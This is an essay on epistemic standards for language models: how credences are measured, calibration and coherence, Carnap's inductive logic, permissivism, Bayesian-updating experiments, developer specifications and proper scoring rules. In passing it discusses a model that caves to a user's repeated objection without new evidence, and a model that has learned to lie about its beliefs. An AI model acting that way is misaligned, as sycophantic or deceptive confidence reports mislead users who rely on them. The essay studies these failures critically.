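# Epistemic goals for AI systems: accuracy, calibration, coherence and well-balanced opinion

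## What are an AI system's credences, and what might they aim at?

An epistemic goal is a standard for judging opinions as opinions, apart from whether they are pleasant or profitable to hold. Truth is the obvious one, but most opinions come in degrees. A doctor, for example, may be nearly certain that a patient has a fever and only fairly sure that the cause is pneumonia. Philosophers and statisticians have long asked what people should aim for in their degrees of confidence. The same question now arises for AI systems, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People act on these models' answers, and they need to treat an answer differently if answers of that kind are right 99 times in 100 than if they are right 6 times in 10, even when both are equally fluent.

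### Credence and the laws of probability

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens with the example of a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. The number can be understood in terms of bets. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain, who cares only about average winnings, would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar only if it rains.

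Credences attach to propositions, and a proposition is what a sentence expresses. "The train will be late" and "Le train sera en retard" express the same proposition, so a person who understands both sentences has a single credence in it.

The laws of probability come down to three axioms. No credence is below 0. A proposition that must be true, such as "the train will be late or it won't", gets 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two credences. Suppose a commuter splits tomorrow morning into four cases:

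| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No snow | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The four numbers add up to 1, as they must. The top row adds up to a credence of 0.20 in snow, and the first column adds up to 0.25 in a late train. Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. Incoherent numbers from language models are easy to find. In the experiments in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. The average totals ran from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the answer appeared as the model's own or as the user's.

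The conditional probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). For the commuter, the probability of a late train given snow is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns E, and nothing stronger, should set their new credence in any proposition to their old credence in it given E. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, write the rule as P₁ = P₀(· | E). If the commuter sees snow, they should therefore raise their credence in a late train from 0.25 to 0.75.

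### Four numbers to choose from

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities belong to tokens, not propositions, so getting a probability for a proposition takes a further step. Researchers have tried four ways to take that step. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate three of them with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

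One can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. If the model is given "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and assigns "True" a probability of 75%, that counts as a credence of 0.75. One can also ask who directed the film and read off the probability of the tokens in the answer. But these probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. They conclude that no context gives a neutral reading.

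A more direct way is to ask "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and take the reply, say "75%", at face value. This stated confidence is the only number of the four that an ordinary user sees. It can also vary with the format in which it is requested. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If all three measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in much the same order. The rank correlations ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical order and the team had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum acceptable value. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one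 lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Sampling estimates a system's credence from how often it gives the same answer, without asking how confident it is. If a system is asked "Who directed Fight Club?" 100 times and answers "David Fincher" 95 times, its estimated credence in that answer is about 0.95. If it answers "David Fincher" 40 times, "Sofia Coppola" 35 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times, the estimate is about 0.40. But the count also depends on the user's settings. One of them, the temperature T, sharpens or flattens the token probabilities by making each proportional to exp(x/T), where x is the raw score (or logit) that the network computes for the token. If the odds between two possible answers are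 3 to 1 when T is 1, they are 9 to 1 when T is 0.5, so agreement rises from 75% to 90% although the network hasn't changed. Keeling and Street think that using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full range of tokens takes care of this distortion, but they still lack a reason to expect agreement to track confidence.

The last method uses a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute while processing a sentence. Researchers train the probe on examples to tell true sentences from false ones, then treat its output for a new sentence as a reading of the model's credence.

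These methods can disagree badly about a single question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put this one to Google's Gemma 2 9B: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Some of the scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer's tokens | Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | Probe |
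|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |

The token probabilities suggest that the model is fairly confident the answer is BMW. Sampling should give a similar result, since at a temperature of 1 the share of each answer settles near its token probability, and "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 samples. The probe, however, ranks "Volvo Buses" first by a wide margin. The probability of "True" is 0.98 for each of two rival manufacturers, so it is hardly a credence in the textbook sense. Gekhman and colleagues also had models state their confidence in numbers, but this performed so poorly in their setting that they left it out of the main comparison. Stated confidence may well have a separate source. Miao and Ungar, in work that *Not One Belief*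 (2026) reviews, found that its direction in the activations was nearly at right angles to that of an accuracy probe.

### Is any of them a credence?

Keeling and Street defend three claims about the practice of attributing credences to language models. Their semantic claim is that researchers who do so generally mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, few of which concern which token follows which, so the attributions are unlikely to be shorthand for facts about tokens. Many of them also say that they care about honesty, and warn that a model could get its numbers right by imitating a well-calibrated person, which suggests that they want more than useful, calibrated numbers.

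Their metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. The best argument is that credences may explain some of a model's abilities. A model that can navigate a simulated space by text commands and then describe it may do so because it has internal states that amount to degrees of confidence about the layout. But it may instead be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Successful probes show that a model's activations carry information about truth, but they don't establish that the model has credences, because a probe could also succeed by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

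The epistemic claim, that current methods may fail to track models' credences even if models have them, is the most damaging for daily practice. Keeling and Street consider several ways to derive a credence from token probabilities. Equating the credence with the probability of "Yes" ignores other affirmative tokens such as "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens is better, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle", so the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1. Dividing by the combined total for yes and no fixes that, but discards "probably" and "unlikely", which surely also express attitudes to the proposition. Nobody has a good way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

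Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, accept almost exactly the bridge that fails here. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If assent has probability 0.60, dissent 0.20, and evasions such as "As an AI language model…" the remaining 0.20, the credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. They suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may come close enough in practice.

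The formula excludes hedged answers by design. A model that answers "I am certain" should have a high credence, and we can check whether it does only if the credence was calculated without such answers. That seems a fair reply to the objection about "probably". But Keeling and Street also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" yield different probabilities, and the reply doesn't address this, since the formula simply picks one wording.

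Hofweber and colleagues also limit their proposal. They take beliefs to be states that are defective if false. On this view, the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are not beliefs, because their function is to fit the text, whether or not it is true. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give them the further function of being true. The formula captures only "revealed" belief, so it would give the wrong credences for a model that had learned to lie. It also does not guarantee that the credences in p and not-p add up to 1. Whether they should is a question about coherence, which Hofweber and colleagues keep out of the definition.

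Another response to the problem of wording is to assign the same credence to all equivalent wordings. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by defining a model's credence over classes of equivalent questions and answers. The numbers that researchers measure are then estimates of that credence, and differences among them are errors in the estimates. This helps only if there is something reasonably steady to estimate.

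Herrmann and Levinstein would look for a model's credences inside the network, where researchers can inspect and alter every number. Bets and payments for good forecasts are the usual ways to elicit honest credences from people, but they don't carry over to a model, because it cannot collect the money and it is unclear whether it would care. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what an internal representation would have to be like to count as belief-like, and they give four standards, each a matter of degree.

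Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about settled matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any usable list of facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had seen this problem in earlier work, with a method for building probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

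Coherence requires that a system's credences roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and that sentences with the same meaning get the same credence. One can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. Uniformity requires that the same method of decoding credences work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. The early evidence on uniformity was somewhat discouraging, because Marks and Tegmark had found that truth corresponded to different directions in the activations for positive and negative statements about cities.

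Use requires that the representation help determine what the model outputs. To test this, a researcher could push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then ask the model what to take out into the rain. If the advice changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, the model was relying on that representation. Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, report related evidence about logits. In perceptual and memory tasks, the answer logits behaved as readouts of an internal decision variable, and models that were free to abstain withheld low-confidence answers nearly optimally. If no representation meets the four standards to a fair degree, Herrmann and Levinstein see little point in attributing beliefs to the model.

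In 2024 they were also sceptical of finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder have since tried it on more capable models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They took 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, rounds of the deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they collected 16 outputs, made up of three reports of probability and 13 decisions, such as whether to order the test or take a bet at given odds. They assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16, inferred it from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. In the best models,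 simply asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power.

That seems to conflict with the unstable stated confidence that Ghosh and colleagues found, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder also found weak models much less consistent. Some of these weak models acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. The tasks also differ, since a model's confidence in its own answer is not the same as the probability it assigns to an outside event.

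How much this settles depends on what "credence" means. The word can refer to an inner state that causes behaviour, or to a number that an observer can use to make sense of an agent's choices. There is now good support for saying that capable models have credences in the second sense, at least in decisions of this kind. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean the first sense, and Smolin and Wilder do not rule out scepticism about whether models have credences in that sense.

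It is also unclear what holds the credence. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. The holder may therefore be the model together with the text in its context. This makes conditionalization awkward to apply. The separate runs received no new facts about the case, so an ideal conditionalizer would have reached the same probability in each. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the rule applies to present models at all, because it is unclear what counts as a model's evidence.

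### Goals without credences

Most of the goals still apply to language models even if the sceptics are right that the models have no credences. One can grade a weather forecast by comparing the stated chance of rain with whether it rained, regardless of whether a person or a formula produced the number. Similarly, one can compare a model's stated probabilities, such as "75%", with the truth or with frequencies, and add them up to see if they are coherent. Keeling and Street point out that engineers can get calibrated probabilities from a model whether or not those probabilities reflect credences. However, a model without credences could not be honest in the sense of stating a number that matches an inner one.

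For credences and stated probabilities alike, the main candidates are these:

- Evidential proportioning, an ideal associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is holding each claim exactly as strongly as the evidence supports it.
- Accuracy is closeness to the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0.
- Calibration is agreement with frequencies: of the claims held at 70%, 70% are true.
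- Coherence is obedience of the whole set of credences to the laws of probability.
- Well-balanced opinion, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes, is a body of opinion that tells its holder enough about the world without too great a risk of error.

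## Should an AI believe exactly as strongly as its evidence warrants?

The maxim that belief should match evidence comes from David Hume's "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748): "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." The chapter is about how far to trust reports of miracles, but Hume starts with ordinary expectations. He calls past observations experiments and, when they conflict, subtracts the smaller number from the larger to find the force of the stronger side. A hundred experiments on one side and fifty on the other leave us in doubt about what to expect, while a hundred against one give us fairly strong assurance.

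Subtracting failures from successes can't be the whole method. Two successes and no failures leave a balance of 2, and so do 1,002 successes and 1,000 failures, but nobody should be equally confident of another success in both cases. Hume also gives no rule for turning a balance into a degree of belief.

Philosophers call the general view evidentialism. W. K. Clifford gave it a moral form in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), with the story of a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an unsound ship and sends it to sea full of passengers. Clifford held the owner guilty even if the ship arrives safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee gave a standard modern definition in *Evidentialism* (1985): an attitude to a proposition is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has then. Whether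 the belief is pleasant or useful doesn't matter. A belief that fits the evidence can still be false, so an AI can meet this goal and be inaccurate.

### From evidence to a number

Making "fit" exact requires a function c(H, E) that gives, as a number, the degree to which a body of evidence E supports a hypothesis H. Someone who proportions belief to evidence then has a credence of c(H, E) in H, where E is all the relevant evidence they have. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent decades working on such functions, called the condition that E include all the relevant evidence the requirement of total evidence. It rules out counting only the evidence that suits one's view.

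The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains the construction with a world of four objects, each of which has or lacks a property B. Such a world has 16 possible complete descriptions. Carnap required the function to obey the laws of probability and to give every description a probability above 0. He also required it to treat the objects alike, so that two descriptions get the same probability if they differ only in which objects are B.

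Many different probability assignments satisfy these conditions. Suppose each of the 16 descriptions gets a probability of 1/16. If the first three objects turn out to be B, two equally probable descriptions remain, so the chance that the fourth is B is still 1/2. With this assignment, no amount of experience changes that chance. In 1950 Carnap proposed a function that does allow experience to change it. The function gives a probability of 1/5 to each possible number of Bs, from none to four, and divides that equally among the descriptions with that number. "All four are B" gets the whole 1/5. "The first three are B and the fourth is not" is one of four descriptions with three Bs, so it gets 1/20. After three Bs, the chance of a fourth is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 0.8.

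In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap made this function one member of an infinite family. A parameter, λ, sets how slowly the probability moves from its starting value towards the observed frequency. If there are k possible outcomes, and s of the n trials so far have had the outcome in question, the probability that the next trial will have it too is

(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

This amounts to adding λ imaginary trials, spread evenly over the possible outcomes, to the n real ones. If 8 of 10 trials succeed and the only outcomes are success and failure (k = 2), the probability of another success is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75 with λ = 2, which gives the function of 1950, and (8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.65 with λ = 10. Someone offered a 70-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the next trial succeeds should buy it with λ = 2 and refuse it with λ = 10, although the evidence is the same. The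 choice of λ matters less as evidence accumulates. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the two probabilities are 0.799 and 0.797.

Logic alone does not pick out a value of λ. Carnap noted that for any two inductive methods, there are some possible worlds in which the first does better than the second. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which people replace when they find a better one. He later wanted more principled reasons for choosing a method, but he also kept enlarging the class of functions he considered adequate.

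The family also has trouble with universal laws. With λ = 2, if all 100 ravens observed so far are black, the probability that the next one is black is 101/102, or about 0.99. The probability that the next 100 are all black is only 101/201, or about one half, and the probability that every raven in an endless series is black is 0. A physicist would hardly accept a credence of 0 in every law of nature. To avoid this, Carnap measured the support for a law by the support for its next instance.

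The results also depend on vocabulary. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. A function that only counts instances therefore gives as much support to "the next emerald is grue" as to "the next emerald is green", even if the next emerald is first examined after the date, when the two predictions conflict. Carnap accepted that the degree of support depends on the language, and he treated the choice of language as a separate problem.

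### Carnap's robot

In *The Aim of Inductive Logic* (1962), Carnap treated the choice of a credence function as a design problem. Suppose we want to build a robot that makes observations, forms credences and acts on them. Its designer has to specify an initial credence function, which gives the robot's credences before it has observed anything. Such a function is a fiction for humans, since nobody has a full set of credences before their first experience.

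The designer can then ask what would go wrong with various specifications. A robot with incoherent credences could accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A robot with an initial credence of 0 in a real possibility could never discover that it was actual, because conditionalization can't raise a credence from 0. And if the robot had no information about two objects but was more confident that one of them was B, it would be making a distinction without a reason. These considerations lead to the conditions Carnap had placed on his functions, plus conditionalization on everything the robot later observes. Carnap thought that rules found in this way could also guide people, within the limits of their abilities. Bas van Fraassen rejects the robot as a model of a rational person.

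The robot fits the reading of Carnap in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* (French, 2015). French argues that Carnap was looking for an inductive logic that was good enough for its purpose, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, rather than the one correct logic, and that he expected to replace his choice as purposes changed.

Engineers choose a language model's training text and training method, rather than writing down its initial credences as the designer of Carnap's robot would. They can test how the model responds to evidence only afterwards.

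### Putnam's diagonal argument

In a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, Hilary Putnam proved that no function of this kind can learn every pattern. The proof requires little more than that a computer could calculate the function's values. In a simplified version, one produces a sequence of objects by repeating two steps:

1. Calculate the probability that the function gives to the next object's being B, given all the objects so far.
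2. If that probability is above 1/2, make the next object not B. Otherwise, make it B.

A computer can carry out these steps, so the sequence follows a computable pattern. Yet the function never gives a probability above 1/2 to the object that actually comes next. The true pattern predicts that object, so the function must give the object at least as high a probability as it gives the pattern. The probability it gives the true pattern therefore never approaches 1, even though every object confirms the pattern.

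Carnap's own function fails on a simple pattern. With λ = 2, the first object has a probability of 1/2 of being B, so it is B. The probability for the second is 2/3, so it is not B. The next two probabilities are 2/4, which gives B, and 3/5, which gives not B. The sequence alternates in this way forever. The pattern is easy to see, but the function uses only the totals, so its probabilities stay near 1/2. A better function could account for alternation, but the same two steps would then produce another sequence on which that function fails.

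Putnam suggested a solution, and Carnap took it up in his reply. Scientists' methods may depend on which hypotheses people actually propose, and in what order. Such a method can learn any computable pattern that somebody has thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Sterkenburg has since argued that Carnap's programme survives if we treat its functions as products of a general Bayesian recipe for building particular methods. Ray Solomonoff's method of the 1960s instead mixes all computable hypotheses at once. It can learn every computable pattern, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

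A language model with fixed weights is a computable function from text to probabilities, so Putnam's argument applies to it too. This matters little in practice, since few of the patterns people care about were designed to defeat a particular model. The argument counts more strongly against the idea of a neutral rule for determining exactly what any evidence supports, because every computable method favours some patterns over others before the evidence comes in.

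### Does the evidence fix a single right credence?

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence in any given proposition. Permissivists hold that it sometimes permits several. They can point to Carnap's parameter, which sets how quickly credences move toward observed frequencies. After 8 successes in 10 trials, different values of the parameter give credences of 0.65 and 0.75 that the next trial will succeed. Both look defensible, and it is hard to say what mistake a person holding either one has made.

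Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial permitted a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is not guilty. The juror could then skip assessing the evidence and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The evidence would permit the resulting belief, and the juror would have to consider it as likely to be true as a belief reached by careful thought. White considers this absurd and concludes that the evidence never permits both beliefs.

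Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that jurors think their own standards for assessing evidence tend to lead to the truth, so they don't see their way of reasoning as chosen at random. They have no such reason to trust the pill. This seems right about the pill, but jurors who admit that other people's standards are just as rational still need some reason to rely on their own.

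Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) defends permissivism using William James's observation that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Someone who cares more about avoiding error may reasonably wait for more evidence before believing. Similarly, a high value of Carnap's λ keeps credences near their starting point for longer. But a person can be too cautious or too hasty, and James's observation doesn't settle where the permitted range ends.

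The dispute affects what we should conclude when two AI systems have the same evidence but different credences. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has made a mistake. If permissivism is true, they may have had different starting points, and their disagreement alone is not evidence of a mistake. I expect uniqueness to be most defensible where the background frequencies are known, as with a card drawn from a shuffled pack. For most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody has produced the function from evidence to credence that uniqueness requires. Permissivism still rules out many credences. For example, eight successes in ten trials do not permit a credence of 0.1 that the next trial will succeed, unless there is other evidence.

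### What counts as a language model's evidence?

A model can proportion its credences to its evidence only if there is an answer to what counts as its evidence. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that there is a clear answer. The candidates are its training text, the prompt, any documents retrieved for it, and what the user keeps telling it.

Language models raise the problem of forgotten evidence, which evidentialists already face with people. Alvin Goldman described a woman who read in a reliable newspaper that broccoli is healthy and still believes it, but has forgotten where she learned it. Her belief seems justified, but she no longer has the evidence. A language model is in a similar position with nearly everything it absorbed in training. Its weights reflect the documents it was trained on but generally don't record which document supported which claim, so the model can't easily reassess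 a claim when its source turns out to be bad.

The effects of training can also outweigh decisive evidence in the prompt. *Embers of autoregression* (2024) explains this with Bayes' rule, which says that P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). Consider rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so it shouldn't matter how common that message is. But if the model estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, it can assign some probability to wrong messages and rate a common wrong message as more probable than a rare right one.

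The prompt is a better candidate, because the model has it in front of it when it answers. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) sets out a theory on which a model treats the prompt much as a Bayesian treats data. Let z be a hidden theme that might have generated the text. The probability of the next token is then

p(next | prompt) = ∫ p(next | z) p(z | prompt) dz.

The prompt shifts probability towards the themes that fit it, and the prediction averages over them. Real models only partly follow this theory. If several examples in a prompt are equally relevant and their order carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction will be the same in any order, but language models' predictions change when the order changes.

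The main danger with retrieved documents is double counting. Suppose an outlet is three times as likely to report a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then triples the odds in favour of the claim. Ten such reports, if independent, multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but ten copies of the same report only triple them.

A user's insistence is testimony, and Hume's chapter has a test for that: compare how likely the testimony would be if it were false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, the credence should fall to

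(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.6.

If the user then repeats the objection without giving a new reason, the model should barely change its credence, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. A model that gives in at the third repetition is responding to something other than evidence, though ignoring the first objection may also be a mistake.

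### Do models revise their credences as evidence requires?

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this in a setting where they could calculate the right answer. A model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round it saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommended one, and then learned which one the user wanted. Each of the 624 possible users had fixed preferences that the model never saw directly. After each round, the team measured how often the model picked the user's favourite flight across 100 new sets.

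The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice. If the user takes a slow, cheap flight, for example, the program rules out every set of preferences under which another flight would have been better. Equal probabilities are the right starting point here because the experimenters tested all 624 users equally, whereas Carnap's λ leaves the choice of starting point open.

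| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Random guessing would score 33%. The original Gemma model did not measurably improve over four further rounds of evidence, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) says that, without special training, models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than the best current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's systems can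 do.

The Bayesian Assistant's guesses were better training data than the correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong, especially in early rounds. A likely explanation is that a correct answer in round 1 depends on facts about the user that nobody could infer from the conversation so far, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess is what the evidence at that point supports. The errors themselves were not the reason, since Gemma barely improved on the original model when Qiu and colleagues trained it on correct answers with random errors mixed in 40% of the time. The benefit of training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses also carried over to hotel recommendations and to a web-shopping task with real products.

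Good recommendations could still come from something other than good credences. In an earlier version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues asked the original models about the user's preferences and worked out which flight their stated beliefs implied. That flight matched the model's actual recommendation only about half the time.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model on this task, although language models are often sensitive to order. When the model trained on the Assistant's guesses disagreed with the Assistant,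 it tended to pick the Assistant's second choice rather than its third.

The team used probes to read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. The estimates in the model trained on guesses were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's. The team then altered the estimates to see if the recommendations would change accordingly. In the model trained on guesses they did to some extent, though no single layer or token accounted for the effect. Copying that model's estimates into the other model made the other model's recommendations more Bayesian, but did not close the gap between the two. So the training seems to have improved both the credences and the way the model uses them. This is good evidence that models can learn to proportion credences to evidence in a small world with known rules, but weaker evidence that they can do so on open questions, where no one can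 calculate the correct credence.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how their models should handle confidence. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. It asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also asks Claude to admit when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Having well-founded confidence and reporting it accurately are separate demands. A model could fail at either one alone, by faithfully reporting credences that are badly out of line with the evidence or by overstating well-founded ones.

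The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, asks models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asks models to explain how much support each view on a disputed topic has and to give it attention accordingly, which is close to Hume's maxim.

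The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec differ in how easily they can be overridden. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sorts them by level of authority. The rule about expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the lowest level, which a developer or user can override even implicitly. The rule against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one level higher. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models meet it perfectly.

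Neither company gives a formula for how much confidence a body of evidence supports, and Carnap's work shows why. A model that has seen 8 successes in 10 trials could put the chance of another success at 65% or at 75% and comply with both documents. It would violate both if it dropped from 75% to 30% only because the user had repeated an objection.

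## Is accuracy the goal that explains the others?

Beliefs that fit the evidence tend to be true, and that may be the only reason to want them. Veritism generalizes this idea, holding that accuracy is the one basic epistemic value and that whatever else is good about an opinion gets its value from accuracy. The best-known attempt to derive another goal from accuracy is in Joyce (1998). *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* argues that incoherent credences are always less accurate than they could have been. The argument needs a measure of accuracy, and most disputes about the argument concern which measure to use.

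### Two ways to score a credence

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a score to a stated credence once the truth is known. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between credences and truth values. For a credence of q in a single claim, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false.

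| Credence | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The two rules differ most over confident errors. Someone certain of a falsehood receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, sees some sense in the infinite penalty, even though it sounds extreme. Like Carnap's robot, a person with a credence of 0 in something true can never correct the error by conditionalizing.

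### Strict propriety

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p in a claim and reports q. Their expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is lowest, at 0, when q = p. The forecaster therefore minimizes their expected penalty only by reporting their actual credence. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65.

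The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Under it, reporting q instead of p raises the expected penalty by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise.

Plain distance from the truth seems simpler than either measure, but it fails the test. If the penalty is 1 − q for a true claim and q for a false one, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)q. For someone who is 70% confident in the claim, this is 0.7 − 0.4q. An honest report of 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 gives 0.30, so that person does best by claiming to be certain.

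Most other powers of the distance also fail, as Joyce showed in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). If the penalty is the distance raised to the power 1.5, the best report for someone whose credence is 0.7 is about 0.84. If the penalty is the distance cubed, the best report is about 0.60. Among penalties of this form, only the square makes it best to report one's actual credence, whatever that credence is.

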